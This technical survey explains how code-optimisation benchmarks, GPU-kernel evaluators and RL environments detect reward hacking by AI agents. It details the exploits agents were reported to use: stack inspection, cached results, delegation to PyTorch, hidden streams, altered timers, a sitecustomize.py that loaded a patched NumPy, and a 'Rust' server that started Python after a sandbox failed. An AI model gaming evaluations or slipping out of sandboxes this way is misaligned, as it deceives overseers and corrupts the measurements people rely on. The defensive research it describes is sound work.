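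Ma and colleagues argue that a genuine speedup never needs to identify its caller, so they treat any new stack inspection as cheating. They allow patches that select a method based on the size or type of the input, because experts' optimisations often do this.

### How the check works

The check reads the diff, which lists the lines a patch adds and removes, and records the line number of every added line in each file. Only these lines can cause the patch to fail, because large libraries already inspect the stack for good reasons, and an agent shouldn't lose its score over existing code.

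The check then skips any new file that no other file in the patch imports, because agents often leave behind small debugging scripts, some of which inspect the stack harmlessly. To find imports, the checker derives the new file's possible module names from its path, so `foo/bar/baz.py` could be `baz`, `bar.baz` or `foo.bar.baz`. It then looks for these names in the import statements of the other files that the patch touches.

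Next, the checker parses the edited version of each remaining file into a syntax tree and looks for calls to the following functions:

| Module | Forbidden functions | What they provide |
|---|---|---|
| `inspect` | `currentframe`, `stack`, `getouterframes`, `getinnerframes`, `trace`, `getframeinfo`, `getsource`, `getsourcefile` | Frames, and the source code of functions |
| `traceback` | `extract_stack`, `format_stack`, `print_stack`, `walk_stack` | The chain of calls |
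| `sys` | `_getframe`, `settrace`, `setprofile` | A chosen frame, or a hook that receives frames as functions run |
| `gc` | `get_referrers`, `get_objects` | Other objects in the program's memory |

Google's list bans the whole `sys` and `inspect` modules, whereas SWE-fficiency bans particular functions, so a patch can still use `sys` for other purposes, as library code often must.

#### Renamed imports

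Python lets a program import a module or function under another name. The following harmless function prints its own line number and the chain of calls, as a programmer might do when looking for a bug:

```python
import inspect as ins
from traceback import print_stack as show

# An older version called inspect.stack() here.
def debug():
    print(ins.currentframe().f_lineno)
    show()
```

The checker uses the import statements to record that `ins` means `inspect` and `show` means `traceback.print_stack`. When it reaches a call, it replaces any alias with the original name and compares the result with the list. The table compares this method with a text search for full names such as `inspect.stack`.

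| Code | Text search | Syntax tree with names resolved |
|---|---|---|
| The comment | Flags it wrongly | Ignores it |
| `ins.currentframe()` | Misses it | Flags `inspect.currentframe` |
| `show()` | Misses it | Flags `traceback.print_stack` |

A search for the bare word `inspect` would find the import on the first line, but it would also flag every comment that mentions the module. If the import was already in the library, that line would not count as added, so the search would report nothing. Because a new call may depend on an old import, the checker parses the whole file and discards findings on old lines only at the end.

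#### Dynamic imports and frame attributes

A program can also import a module without an import statement, through a function call such as `__import__('inspect')` or `importlib.import_module('inspect')`. The checker can still read the module's name from the syntax tree, but only if the name is written out in full as a string.

The last rule covers attributes that lead to a frame, whatever object they belong to. The main one is `.f_back`, which links a frame to its caller's frame. Others are `.tb_frame`, which leads to a frame from an error's traceback, and `.gi_frame` and `.ag_frame`, which lead to frames from generators (functions that pause and resume). The rule is useful because code that obtains a frame by an unlisted route will usually still need `.f_back` to find its caller. An earlier version of *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) also listed `.cr_frame`, the equivalent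 for coroutines. The later version omits it without giving a reason.

### What happens to a flagged patch

A patch that fails the check gets the same score as one that breaks the library's tests or leaves the library unchanged. If the expert's speedup was 5, that score is 1/5, or 0.2. An agent that can't find a genuine speedup therefore doesn't lower its score by trying to cheat. It may score higher than an honest agent whose patch slows the library down, since halving the speed on the same task would score 0.1. Returning `None` in an evolutionary search, as Google Cloud recommends, is harsher because the candidate leaves no descendants.

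Ma and colleagues say that "some agents" inspected the stack but give no count, so the paper doesn't show how much cheating the check prevents. They confirmed that it rejects the offending patches they had already found and passes all the experts' patches. The rejections are weak evidence, because the check was written to catch those patches. The experts' patches are a better test of false rejects, since the experts were solving real performance problems and had no reason to avoid the listed names.

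One expert's patch does use stack inspection. It speeds up `find_stack_level`, a pandas function that itself examines the stack. The paper doesn't explain how this patch passes the check, but it mentions that a "pragma" can suppress a finding, which may be the reason. A pragma is usually a comment that tells a checker to skip a line, so the evaluator should ignore any that the agent wrote.

One agent's patch shows the benefit of a narrow list of banned features. GPT-5 Mini made the pandas function `to_dict` 1.98 times faster, while the expert's patch made it 1.38 times faster. GPT-5 Mini's patch reads an optional attribute with `getattr(self, "_values", None)`, so Google's list and AST-GUARD would both have rejected it. Ma and colleagues consider the patch harder to maintain than the expert's, but they don't call it cheating.

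### Results cached between runs

A patch can also distort the timing without inspecting its caller. A workload script runs the same operation many times to get a stable measurement. One pandas script times 1,000 repetitions of 5 calls each, always on the same data. A patch that stores the first result and returns it on every later call does the work once in 5,000 calls. If the lookup takes almost no time, the operation appears about 5,000 times faster, although a user who calls it once gains nothing.

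Scanning for names doesn't help, because a cache can be an ordinary dictionary. Caching is also a legitimate way to speed up a program. In a matplotlib task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stored the most recent rotation matrix and reused it whenever the angle stayed the same. Its patch achieved a speedup of 2.4, compared with 1.9 for the expert's patch. Whether the caching helps users depends on how often their programs repeat an angle, which a static check can't determine from the patch's source code.

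Ma and colleagues therefore changed how the benchmark measures time. Their software finds the call to `timeit.repeat` in the workload's syntax tree and replaces it with a loop that runs each repetition in a new child process. Each child starts with a copy of the parent's memory, and anything it stores disappears when it exits. Since the parent never runs the workload, no child inherits a stored result from an earlier repetition.

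A patch can still appear faster by caching results within a repetition. In the pandas example, each child process makes five calls, so a patch that caches the first result can appear up to five times faster. Making one call per child would prevent this but require starting more processes. Changing the data between calls would also prevent it.

A patch can also move work into the library's import. The paper says that each repetition imports the library afresh, but its printed code copies a parent process that has already imported it. The timer starts after the import in either case, so the measured time excludes this work.

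### Legitimate inspection and other ways to recognise a timed run

A rule against stack inspection suits most of these nine libraries but would cause problems for some others. The Python library of Sentry, an error-monitoring service, walks up the call stack to find which line of a user's program sent a database query. An agent asked to speed up that code would probably have to write new lines that inspect the stack.

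*Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them* (Shetty and Jain, 2025) describes a case of this kind from GSO, a similar benchmark with 102 tasks. Pydantic, a data validation library, listed the entire call stack each time it created a certain kind of model. A developer had suggested fetching only the frame it needed, with `sys._getframe(2)`. Google's Gemini instead deleted the code that used the stack, which made the operation almost instant but meant that Python could no longer save these models to a file. SWE-fficiency's check would have rejected the developer's fix because it added a forbidden call, and passed Gemini's patch because it only removed one. A possible remedy is to send a patch to a reviewer if the function it edits already inspected the stack.

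The check also ignores existing code that a patch puts to new use. If the library already has a helper function that reports the caller, a patch can call it without using any forbidden name. Ma and colleagues deliberately allow this so that patches are not penalised for what the library already contained.

The rule about unused files assumes that a file has no effect if no other file imports it, which is not always true. In GSO, o3 added a file named `sitecustomize.py`, which Python runs automatically at startup. The file made the benchmark load a different copy of NumPy, with a replacement function inserted. Because no file needs to import `sitecustomize.py`, the SWE-fficiency check could have classed it as a harmless leftover script. A simple correction would be to treat such special filenames as always in use.

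A patch can often detect the workload from its data alone. The agent has the script, so it can see the size, type and arrangement of the input, and Ma and colleagues found patches that relied on these details. Such code uses no reflection and can look much like the legitimate tuning that the benchmark allows, except that it stops working when the input changes slightly. Timing the patch on inputs the agent has never seen is a more direct defence than any list of blocked names.

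GSO uses a language model, GPT-5, to judge whether a patch is a reward hack, which a list can't do. GPT-5 reads the tests, the expert's patch and the agent's patch, then classifies the agent's patch several times, and GSO uses the majority verdict. This is also a static check, since GPT-5 works from the source code, but its verdict can depend on what the code is for. According to Shetty and Jain, it classed 30% of attempts as hacks on average, and 18% of attempts were hacks that passed the correctness tests. These figures cover hacks of every kind, so they don't show how common stack inspection is. The researchers tuned the judge by reviewing hundreds of the hacks it had reported, which reveals more about its false alarms than about the hacks it missed.

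*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested a similar judge on programming problems where agents could easily hard-code the expected answers or edit the test files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. Claude's matplotlib cache is a harder case, because the same code could be a useful optimisation or a trick that helps only in the benchmark. Evolutionary search would make the judge's task even harder, since the search usually has no expert's patch to compare with and may produce thousands of candidates. Running the judge only on candidates about to become parents would reduce the number of checks.

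## GPU kernels and compiler passes: how much the checks catch

A GPU kernel is a function that runs on a graphics processor, where thousands of threads apply it to different parts of the data at once. Machine learning frameworks such as PyTorch include kernels for common operations like matrix multiplication. A specialist can often write a faster kernel by combining several operations in one, which reduces reads and writes to the GPU's memory. In kernel-writing benchmarks, a language model is given a short PyTorch program, the reference, and has to write a faster replacement, usually in CUDA, NVIDIA's extension of C++, or in Triton, a kernel language embedded in Python. The evaluator runs both programs on the same random inputs and accepts the replacement if its outputs match the reference's within a small tolerance for rounding. It then times many runs, and the usual score is the speedup,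 the reference's time divided by the replacement's.

A candidate can pass the correctness test by calling the same PyTorch operations as the reference, which is called delegation. Timing is also easier to cheat on a GPU than on an ordinary processor, because Python puts each GPU job in a queue, or stream, and continues without waiting for the job to finish. A timer that measures only one stream misses work that the candidate puts in another.

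According to the survey of kernel-writing systems in *CompoundingKernel* (2026), the speedups reported for the AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary search, turned out to come from exploiting these weaknesses, and a hardened benchmark followed. Several groups have since counted the cheats their defences caught, which few of the Python projects did.

### PassNet: operations that never appear by name

Machine learning compilers turn a model's graph of operations into kernels through a series of passes, each of which replaces a pattern in the graph with something faster. In *PassNet*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models write such passes for 200 tasks covering 2,060 small graphs from real models. Each pass has a matcher, which describes the operations to look for, and a rewriter, which supplies the replacement. The agent can revise its pass up to 50 times and gets a score each time.

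During development, 29% to 50% of the submissions from frontier models contained some form of exploit. The most common was delegation, in which the rewriter called PyTorch's own operations. Delegating would have raised the models' scores. Unmodified PyTorch scores 1 on the benchmark's combined measure, so a pass that handed all the work back to PyTorch would have scored close to 1, while the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.448 with the defences in place. Many of its passes gave wrong results, and the correct ones were on average slower than the code they replaced.

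The first defence is a static check that parses the pass into a syntax tree and blocks forbidden calls, such as `torch.matmul`, except in exempt functions. It intercepted 78% of violations. Some exemptions are probably unavoidable, because a matcher has to name the operations it looks for. One published matcher contains calls to `torch.roll` and `layer_norm`, which would count as delegation in a rewriter.

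Ordinary operators get past a syntax-tree check for PyTorch calls. In the line `c = a + b`, the tree shows only an addition and three variable names. Python chooses which operation to perform when the line runs, based on the types of `a` and `b`. It adds whole numbers itself, but for tensors, PyTorch's arrays of numbers, it runs PyTorch's own addition kernel on the GPU. Forbidding plus signs would block legitimate code, which needs them to calculate sizes and positions and, in Triton kernels, to do the actual computation.

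Liu and colleagues therefore added a runtime check. PyTorch sends every tensor operation, however it is written, through a central dispatcher that selects the kernel to run. The evaluator uses a special type of tensor that intercepts each operation at the dispatcher and blocks it unless it is on an allowlist. This detects operations that have no recognisable name in the source, but it only covers code that runs during the test, whereas a syntax tree also includes the branches that the program skips.

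According to the paper, this layer "exclusively identifies 18% of violations missed by AST inspection". That could mean 18% of all violations, or 18% of the 22% that the static check missed.

| Reading | Static check | Added by interception | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% of all violations | 78% | 18% | 4% |
| 18% of the violations that the static check missed | 78% | 4% | 18% |

The smaller remainder seems more likely, because a layer's exclusive contribution is usually a share of the total. If each exploiting submission contains one violation, the remainder is 1% to 2% of all submissions on the first reading and 5% to 9% on the second. Even at the low end, the earlier formula for independent candidates gives a search with 100 candidates about a 69% chance of letting at least one cheat through.

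Both readings also depend on how the researchers counted violations. The total leaves out any exploit that got past every layer unnoticed, so the true catch rate may be lower than 78%.

#### Stale memory

Another problem came from the order in which the evaluator ran the reference and the candidate. When a program releases GPU memory, PyTorch keeps the block for reuse without erasing it. If the evaluator runs the reference first and then releases its output, a candidate that requests an empty array may receive the same block, with the correct answer still in it. A candidate that computes nothing can then pass the correctness test, perhaps by accident.

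Banning unfilled arrays would be impractical because a genuine kernel usually needs one for its output. Liu and colleagues instead reversed the order, running the candidate before the reference, so candidates that relied on the reference's leftover answer now fail the correctness test. Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, run the reference first but keep its output in memory until the comparison ends, so PyTorch can't give that memory to the candidate.

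### KernelGuard: turning a judge's findings into rules

KernelBot hosts open competitions in which people and coding agents submit GPU kernels. Its evaluation code is public, so competitors can study it for weaknesses. Google Cloud advises hiding the scoring logic to prevent this. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues describe a defence they added to three live competitions for AMD's GPUs. It combines static rules written by experts, physical speed limits and a language model judge.

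#### Physical speed limits

A kernel can't finish before the GPU has moved the necessary data and done the necessary arithmetic. Since a GPU can do both at once, the slower of the two sets the limit:

shortest possible time = max(operations ÷ peak operations per second, bytes ÷ bytes per second)

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA benchmark, gives an example on the company's B200 GPU. The task moves about 126 megabytes, which takes about 0.016 milliseconds at the chip's 8 terabytes per second. The arithmetic takes longer, so the lower limit on run time is 0.06 milliseconds. A candidate that appears to finish in 0.01 milliseconds has probably skipped some of the work or produced a false timing. Google Cloud also recommends checking for implausibly short run times, and this calculation provides a threshold for each task.

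Rejecting programs whose measured time is below the shortest possible time catches only extreme cheating. Lin and colleagues found that a program can be ten times faster than PyTorch and still take more than ten times that minimum. A cheat that halved such a program's measured time would still leave it at more than five times the minimum, so the check would miss it.

The limit can also be wrong. NVIDIA's tool calculates it from array sizes and ignores the arrays' contents, so code that takes a legitimate shortcut for repetitive data could run in less time than the limit. Lin and colleagues therefore treat a time below the limit as a reason to inspect both the candidate and the calculation. KernelGuard uses "conservative" limits, presumably to allow for such errors.

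#### From judge to rule

KernelGuard's judge can use tools to investigate a submission. When it is highly confident that it has found a cheat, the system turns the finding into a static rule. The competitions received 182,798 submissions in 32 days, or about four a minute, so investigating every one with a language model would be expensive. A rule costs almost nothing to run, and people can inspect it. *CompoundingKernel* lists another kernel-writing system, CAKE, whose verification rules also come from past failures.

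A rule describes the code in which a cheat appeared, so a competitor may be able to evade it by writing the same cheat differently. The judge then has to find the new version before a rule can block it. A judge's mistake can also do more harm once it becomes a rule, because the rule will reject every honest submission that contains the same code. AST-GUARD's ban on `getattr` probably rejected honest work by GPT-5.4 in this way. One precaution would be to run each new rule on an archive of kernels known to be honest, much as Ma and colleagues tested their check on the experts' patches.

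#### What the drop in hacks shows

In the part of the 32 days before KernelGuard, 3.45% of submissions were hacks (4,889 of 141,800). In the rest, the rate was 0.37% (152 of 40,998). At the earlier rate, the later period would have had about 1,414 hacks.

That difference would be far too large to be chance if the submissions were independent, but they probably weren't. An agent can submit hundreds of versions of the same exploit, so the rate might have dropped sharply because a few competitors left. Competitors may also behave differently later in a competition, when they are refining a kernel that already works. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these effects from KernelGuard's. Introducing KernelGuard on a different date in each of the three competitions would have helped, because a drop after each introduction would be hard to explain any other way.

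The measured hack rate also depends on how the researchers identified hacks. If they relied on KernelGuard's own rules and judge, they counted any exploit that fooled KernelGuard as an honest submission. The measured rate would then fall whether competitors stopped cheating or switched to cheats that KernelGuard can't detect. Experts could distinguish the two by reviewing a random sample of accepted submissions from each period. Without such a review, the figures are good evidence that recognisable hacks became rarer, but weak evidence that other hacks did.

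### SOL-ExecBench: what a ban on features could have caught

*SOL-ExecBench* contains 235 problems drawn from 124 AI models. To produce strong baseline solutions, Lin and colleagues had groups of agents work in rounds, with each new group able to see and build on the valid solutions so far. This resembles evolutionary program search, and an undetected cheat could spread from one round to the next. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reports that once an agent had gamed the evaluator, its later attempts tended to use the same exploit.

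The evaluator rejected 589 of roughly 4,060 submissions (14.5%). It used runtime checks and a language model that read each submission's source code before the code ran. The last column of the table gives an estimate of whether a static ban on language features could have caught each type of exploit.

| Exploit | Rejected | Share of all submissions | Could a ban catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower numerical precision than the task requires | 259 | 6.4% | Mostly no |
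| Altered timing functions | 134 | 3.3% | Yes, if the change is visible in the source |
| Work hidden on another stream | 100 | 2.5% | Often, but it would block honest uses too |
| Reuse of a stored output | 67 | 1.6% | No |
| Parallel forks, background threads, or skipping the work after the first check | 29 (by subtraction) | 0.7% | Forks and threads, yes; skipped work, no |

Even if a ban had caught every altered timer, every hidden stream and all 29 of the rarer cases, it would have stopped only 263 of the 589 submissions, or 45%. The other 326 lowered the precision or reused an output.

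PassNet's static check caught 78%, but the mix of exploits was different. Most of PassNet's violations were probably delegation, which often appears in code as a call to a named function. NVIDIA's agents were allowed to use PyTorch operations, so delegation to PyTorch wasn't a violation and isn't in the table. The share of cheating that a static check can catch therefore depends heavily on what the task forbids.

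**Altered timing functions.** Some candidates replaced the function that reports elapsed time. Siboni and colleagues used a rule about attribute assignments for steel-rolling programs that would catch the simplest way of doing this. Lin and colleagues record the memory addresses of the important timing functions before the candidate runs and compare them afterwards. This catches a replacement made by any method, if it is still in place at the end. Timing the candidate from a separate process would prevent it from altering the clock.

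A static check can look for the functions that create threads, forks and streams, but it can miss features that create a stream internally. For example, PyTorch can record a sequence of GPU jobs and replay it later, and it makes the recording on its own stream. In one submission, a kernel from another library ran while PyTorch was recording but was not recorded. The first run produced the correct answer, but the timed replays did no work and finished almost instantly. A programmer could make the same mistake without intending to cheat.

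Lin and colleagues disallow extra streams. They acknowledge that this restricts legitimate kernels, which may be unable to fully reproduce a baseline generated by PyTorch's compiler. They accept this limit because large language-model kernels usually gain little from running several streams at once.

**Stored outputs.** Some candidates saved the result during the correctness test and returned it during the timed runs, recognising the repeated input by its memory address. Like the caches in SWE-fficiency, this uses no language feature more suspicious than a dictionary. The evaluator now copies the inputs before every run and shifts their addresses by 256 bytes, so the saved address no longer matches.

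**Lowered precision.** The largest group calculated in 16-bit numbers when the task called for 32-bit ones, then converted the result back. The 16-bit numbers take less time to move and multiply. Legitimate kernels routinely convert between number formats, so a ban on conversions would reject many of them. Lin and colleagues permit lower precision when the input and output formats match and the result meets a tight tolerance. Whether a conversion counts as cheating therefore depends on the task and the size of the error, and a list of features can't account for either.

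One exception is code that changes PyTorch's global settings for reducing the precision of every matrix multiplication. A static check can look for these changes, and Tam and colleagues reject candidates that make them. They also restore the settings before timing the reference, because a candidate could otherwise improve its speedup by making the reference slower.

A few submissions contained precompiled machine code, encoded as text and loaded at run time, to evade source-code inspection. Parsers and language models can't easily determine what such text does. A static check can still ban the functions that load it, which is a good reason to put them on a denylist even when legitimate kernels rarely use them.

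### Checking that the kernel did the work

When the rules require a new kernel, an evaluator has to distinguish a program that uses its own kernel from one that includes a kernel for show. Tam and colleagues try to do this before the program runs. Their agents revised a kernel 50 times for each of 50 tasks from KernelBench, a widely used set of kernel-writing problems. A static check based on Python's syntax tree rejects a candidate if it:

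- contains no CUDA kernel
- delegates all of the reference's operations to a framework or compiler
- replaces timing functions, the reference or the evaluation code
- modifies its inputs in place
- starts background threads or processes, or moves timed work to a stream that isn't synchronised with the main one.

A rejected candidate cannot become the best attempt on its task. The ban on process spawning appears next to the ban on hidden streams because both features can move work to where the timer doesn't measure it.

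Python programs commonly store CUDA code as a string and compile it later, so the Python syntax tree contains that code only as a single piece of text. A checker can search the text for `__global__`, the keyword that marks a CUDA kernel, but parsing the Python doesn't reveal whether the kernel overwrites an input or does any useful work. A separate CUDA parser could help. Triton kernels are easier to check because they are Python functions, marked with `@triton.jit`, and appear in full in the tree.

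#### Static reachability

Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts. The model gets no reward unless the program's entry point refers to at least one kernel defined in the program, either directly or through other functions and classes. To check this, they find all the kernels in the syntax tree, then collect every name mentioned in the entry point. If a name belongs to a function or class in the file, they also collect the names inside it, and they repeat this until they find no new names.

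Suppose the entry point references `run_layer`, which references a kernel named `scale`. The file also contains a kernel named `old_scale`, which nothing references. The check collects `run_layer` and `scale`, and the program passes. If `run_layer` called a PyTorch operation instead of `scale`, the program would fail, even though it still contained both kernels.

Tehrani and colleagues say that the check ensures a kernel is "actually launched during evaluation", but it can't guarantee that, because it follows names without working out which branches the program will take. One of the six kinds of cheat they describe puts the kernel in a branch that never runs, where the check still finds its name. They use GPT-5 to judge the programs that pass, with a prompt that lists the known cheats and includes a category for unknown ones.

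#### Recording what ran

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DR. KERNEL*, also trained a model with reinforcement learning, but they tested whether a kernel ran. Their software modifies Triton's kernel launcher to record every launch. It runs each candidate in PyTorch's training and evaluation modes, because a program can check which mode is on and skip the work in one. If the software records no Triton launch, the candidate counts as incorrect.

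Liu, Xu and colleagues had evidence that a simpler static check was inadequate. An earlier model, AutoTriton, had received no reward during training for code without the `@triton.jit` marker. When they tested the released model on KernelBench's single-operation tasks, about 10% of its output was still hacks, such as kernels that the program never called. The rule required only the marker, and the model had learned to include it.

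*KernelGenBench* (2026) follows a static scan for forbidden calls with a runtime check. The evaluator runs the candidate and saves the output, then replaces the Triton kernel with a function that does nothing and runs the program again. If the output is the same, the kernel made no difference, and the evaluator flags the candidate. The evaluator must keep the first output in memory during the second run. Otherwise, the disabled kernel's empty array could reuse that memory and still contain the old answer, and the evaluator would wrongly flag a candidate that does use its kernel.

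Applying the three tests to the six kinds of cheat from Tehrani and colleagues gives the following results. They come from the descriptions of the tests, not from an experiment.

| Cheat | Name is reachable | A kernel ran | Disabling the kernel changes the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the PyTorch operation and uses no kernel | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Defines a kernel but never calls it | Caught | Caught | Caught |
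| Puts the kernel in a branch that never runs | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Runs the kernel and ignores its result | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Uses PyTorch, then copies the result with a kernel | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Uses a kernel to add zero or multiply by one | Missed | Missed | Missed |

In the last two rows, the kernel runs and the output depends on it, but PyTorch does all the useful computation. PassNet could catch both by intercepting operations, because the call to PyTorch still goes through the dispatcher, whatever the candidate does with the result. The allowlist would have to exclude the operations that the candidate was supposed to implement.

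Similarly, the runtime checks in *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Ascend AI processors, require the measured work to come from the submitted kernel but allow the low-level building blocks that a legitimate kernel needs.

A candidate can also use a real kernel for a small part of the task and leave the rest to PyTorch. Liu, Xu and colleagues call this "lazy optimization" and treat it separately from cheating. On KernelBench's second level, 30.6% of AutoTriton's kernels were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch, but only 9.2% were at least 1.2 times as fast. Requiring a larger speedup makes trivial kernels less rewarding without limiting how much PyTorch a candidate may use.

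### Judging the computation itself

Language model judges can assess whether a kernel performs the intended calculation. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) used two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, after adding hidden tests and correcting the baseline used to calculate speedups. Each judge received the reference, the candidate's code and its measured results. The audit found six confirmed hacks that had passed the improved tests. Judges can therefore catch hacks that good tests miss, although the count excludes any that both judges missed.

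A mathematical proof would be more reliable than a judge's opinion. *LARK* (2026) describes a system that accepts a kernel only if the Lean proof assistant has checked a proof that the kernel computes the same function as the PyTorch reference. The system also requires proof that the kernel terminates, causes no faults, and has no threads that interfere with one another. This static check does not use a list of forbidden features, and it rejects any kernel that lacks a proof, including some that may be correct.

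The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so it doesn't measure rounding errors. A kernel that uses 16-bit numbers where the task calls for 32-bit ones can compute the same function under that assumption. Catching this substitution, the most common exploit in *SOL-ExecBench*, would still require a numerical test.

No check on the candidate code can fix a faulty task. According to the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, METR's quality filters removed 43 of the benchmark's tasks. Some required a calculation that always gives the same answer, such as the average of a softmax, whose outputs always add up to 1. With 100 outputs, the average is always 0.01. A kernel that returns this constant is fast and correct for every input, and its source contains nothing that a static check should forbid. Tam and colleagues excluded three tasks whose correct output is zero or nearly zero, and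 eight in which algebra removes most of the computation.

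## Avalon-M1: build-time checks for Rust and OCaml programs

A kernel that delegates its work usually hands it to PyTorch, but a program meant to be a whole database or compiler could delegate to almost anything on the machine. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, faced this problem while training a language model at the company General Reasoning. The model works as an organisation of up to nine agents, with a chief executive and up to eight specialists sharing files and a message board. It trained on 147 environments, each a collection of tasks with software to score them. In one family of environments, the agents build a well-known type of system from scratch, such as a C compiler, a Prolog interpreter or a server like Redis, a popular in-memory database. The environment sets the language (Rust, Go, C, OCaml or Python) and scores the finished program on hidden test cases.

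The system uses reinforcement learning, not evolutionary search, so it keeps no database of programs to build on, but the score still shapes the code in much the same way. In most environments, the organisation attempts a task 16 times, and training encourages the attempts that score above the group's average and discourages the rest. In a real case described below, the best honest score was 289 and a cheat scored 1,247. If 15 honest attempts scored 289 and one cheat scored 1,247, the average would be about 349, so training would discourage all 15 honest attempts and encourage only the cheat.

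A cheat spreads through the model rather than through copied code, so the same trick can turn up in unrelated tasks. Zarov and colleagues also cite research in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks later misbehaved in other ways, including sabotage.

They therefore audited the environments throughout training. Every one to three days, they searched the records of 10,000 to 100,000 sessions for suspicious commands and scores, and rebuilt the three best programs in each environment to see what those programs did. They made 305 fixes to the code of 114 environments. Fifteen environments needed a fix for delegation, which the build-time checks described here address. Sixty had leaked reference answers to the agents, mostly through error messages and other feedback.

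### Four cases of delegation

The first case that Zarov and colleagues found was a "Rust" Redis server whose main function started a server written in Python. The evaluator was supposed to prevent this by running the program in an inner sandbox, inside the one where the agents worked. But it ran Bubblewrap, the tool that creates the inner sandbox, as root (the administrator account), which doesn't work under the outer sandbox's restrictions. When Bubblewrap failed, the evaluator reported nothing and ran the program without the inner sandbox, as root and with access to every file. A copy of Python was also left on the machine, in a directory the system doesn't search by default.

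The other three cases used different routes:

- A Markdown parser in Go contained a Markdown library that the agents had copied from Go's own installation and given a new package name.
- A C compiler produced assembly code that called `gcc`, the standard C compiler. The evaluator linked and ran this output outside the inner sandbox.
- A Python version of the version-control program git passed three-way merges, which combine two edited copies of a file, to an existing tool called `diff3`.

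Zarov and colleagues concluded that "from scratch in Rust" is a claim about a program's source code and how it was built, and that you can't verify it by watching the program run. The evaluator now checks the claim before the program starts.

### The Rust rules

#### No unsafe code

The evaluator passes the compiler the flag `-F unsafe_code`, where F stands for "forbid". According to the Rust Project's *Lint Levels*, a page of the compiler's manual, the weaker level "deny" also turns a violation into an error, but a line in the source can lower that level. Trying to lower "forbid" is itself an error, and the page's example of this uses `unsafe_code`.

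The ban covers blocks marked `unsafe` and, according to the Rust Project's description of the check, attributes that set a function's name or location in the compiled file. If two functions end up with the same name, the program may call the wrong one, and Rust's guarantees no longer hold.

Banning unsafe code limits what Rust programs can do and how fast they can run. In *Making Rust supply chain attacks harder with Cackle*, Lattimore (2023) ran his checker, Cackle, on several popular Rust programs to find packages that use files, processes, the network or unsafe code without permission. A little under half of the packages needed no permission, and among the rest, the most common need by far was unsafe code. Most of those packages offered something low-level that safe Rust couldn't provide, or couldn't provide efficiently. General Reasoning's software tasks measure progress by the share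 of tests passed, so slower code probably does the agents little harm. The ban would do more harm in a search for the fastest sorting routine.

#### No process spawning

The compiler flag alone wouldn't have stopped the Redis server, because Rust's standard library lets safe code start a process. The evaluator therefore inspects the finished executable and rejects it if it imports `fork`, `posix_spawn`, `system`, `popen` or any function in the `exec` family. These are the C library functions that start programs, and Rust's standard library relies on them, so the check works regardless of what the source code called them or how many layers of Rust lay in between.

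This check depends on the ban on unsafe code, because unsafe code can include assembly instructions that start a program without calling any named function. Safe Rust can start a program only through a named function, barring bugs in the compiler or the standard library.

Checking the finished executable also avoids some false rejects, because the linker, which joins the compiled pieces together, usually leaves out functions the program never uses. Lattimore cites this as an advantage of Cackle, which also examines the executable. If a library contains code for writing files but the program uses only other parts of the library, Cackle doesn't report that code.

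General Reasoning's builds copy the C library into the executable instead of loading it from the system when the program starts. The executable then contains `fork` itself and doesn't strictly import it. The evaluator presumably also searches the file for function names, which works only if nothing has removed them first.

Zarov and colleagues apply the same rule to programs that the submission produces, such as a compiler's output. The rule has less support there because the ban on unsafe code covers the compiler's Rust source but not the assembly code it writes, which Rust treats as text. That assembly could make a system call directly, and the search for function names would miss it. The evaluator could also scan the output for system-call instructions, which a compiler that uses the C library for input and output has little reason to produce.

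#### Checked linking

Rust programs can include libraries written in other languages. The `link` attribute names a compiled library for the compiler to add to the program, according to *external blocks*, a page of the Rust Project's language reference. Safe Rust allows this attribute.

Such a compiled library can do harm even though safe code normally can't call its functions. It can contain routines that run automatically when the program starts, or a function with the same name as one the program already calls. Even declaring outside functions without using them can break Rust's guarantees, according to the Rust Project, so the 2024 edition of the language requires the word `unsafe` on the block that declares them. The 2021 edition accepts the block without it, and a project's own configuration file sets which edition it uses.

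The evaluator reads the compiler's linker command, which lists every file that will go into the executable. It allows only files from the new build directory, the compiler's own libraries and a fixed set of system libraries. This allowlist works however the program links a library. Searching the source for the `link` attribute would miss other routes, such as the one Lattimore describes, in which a build script adds extra linker arguments.

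cargo-caps, another Rust checker, is stricter about what a compiled C library might do. It assumes that any package linked to one can do anything, and so can every package that depends on it. Its developer would let a trusted person vouch for exceptions. General Reasoning's fixed set of system libraries serves a similar purpose.

#### Checked dependencies

The ban on unsafe code doesn't protect against packages by other people, which Rust programs usually rely on. When Rust's build tool, Cargo, downloads and compiles these packages, it tells the compiler to cap all such checks at "allow", even those set to "forbid". The Rust Project explains that this keeps the packages' warnings from cluttering the output.

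The evaluator gets the full list of packages from Cargo and accepts only those that are part of the submission or match the recorded fingerprint of an approved copy. No package may link to a library written in another language or contain a build script or procedural macro. Cargo runs a build script before compiling the package, and the compiler runs a procedural macro to generate more code. The Rust Project says that both share a flaw, "arbitrary code execution", and is looking for ways to sandbox them.

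If the evaluator allowed build scripts or procedural macros, building the program would mean running the agents' code, and the check would no longer be static. For example, a build script could run `gcc` on a set of test programs and save the results in the source. A procedural macro can also evade a checker. The documentation for Cackle's *cargo-acl 0.9.0* warns that a macro might detect that Cackle is running and generate different code.

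#### A controlled build and a clean machine

The same source can produce different executables, depending on the compiler and its settings. For example, an environment variable can add a compiler flag that caps checks at "warn", which would reduce the ban on unsafe code to a warning. Each build therefore starts with no environment variables, no network connection and new, empty directories, and uses a fixed version of the compiler. The evaluator records a fingerprint of the compiler when it sets up the task and checks that it still matches before every build, because an altered compiler could ignore all the other rules.

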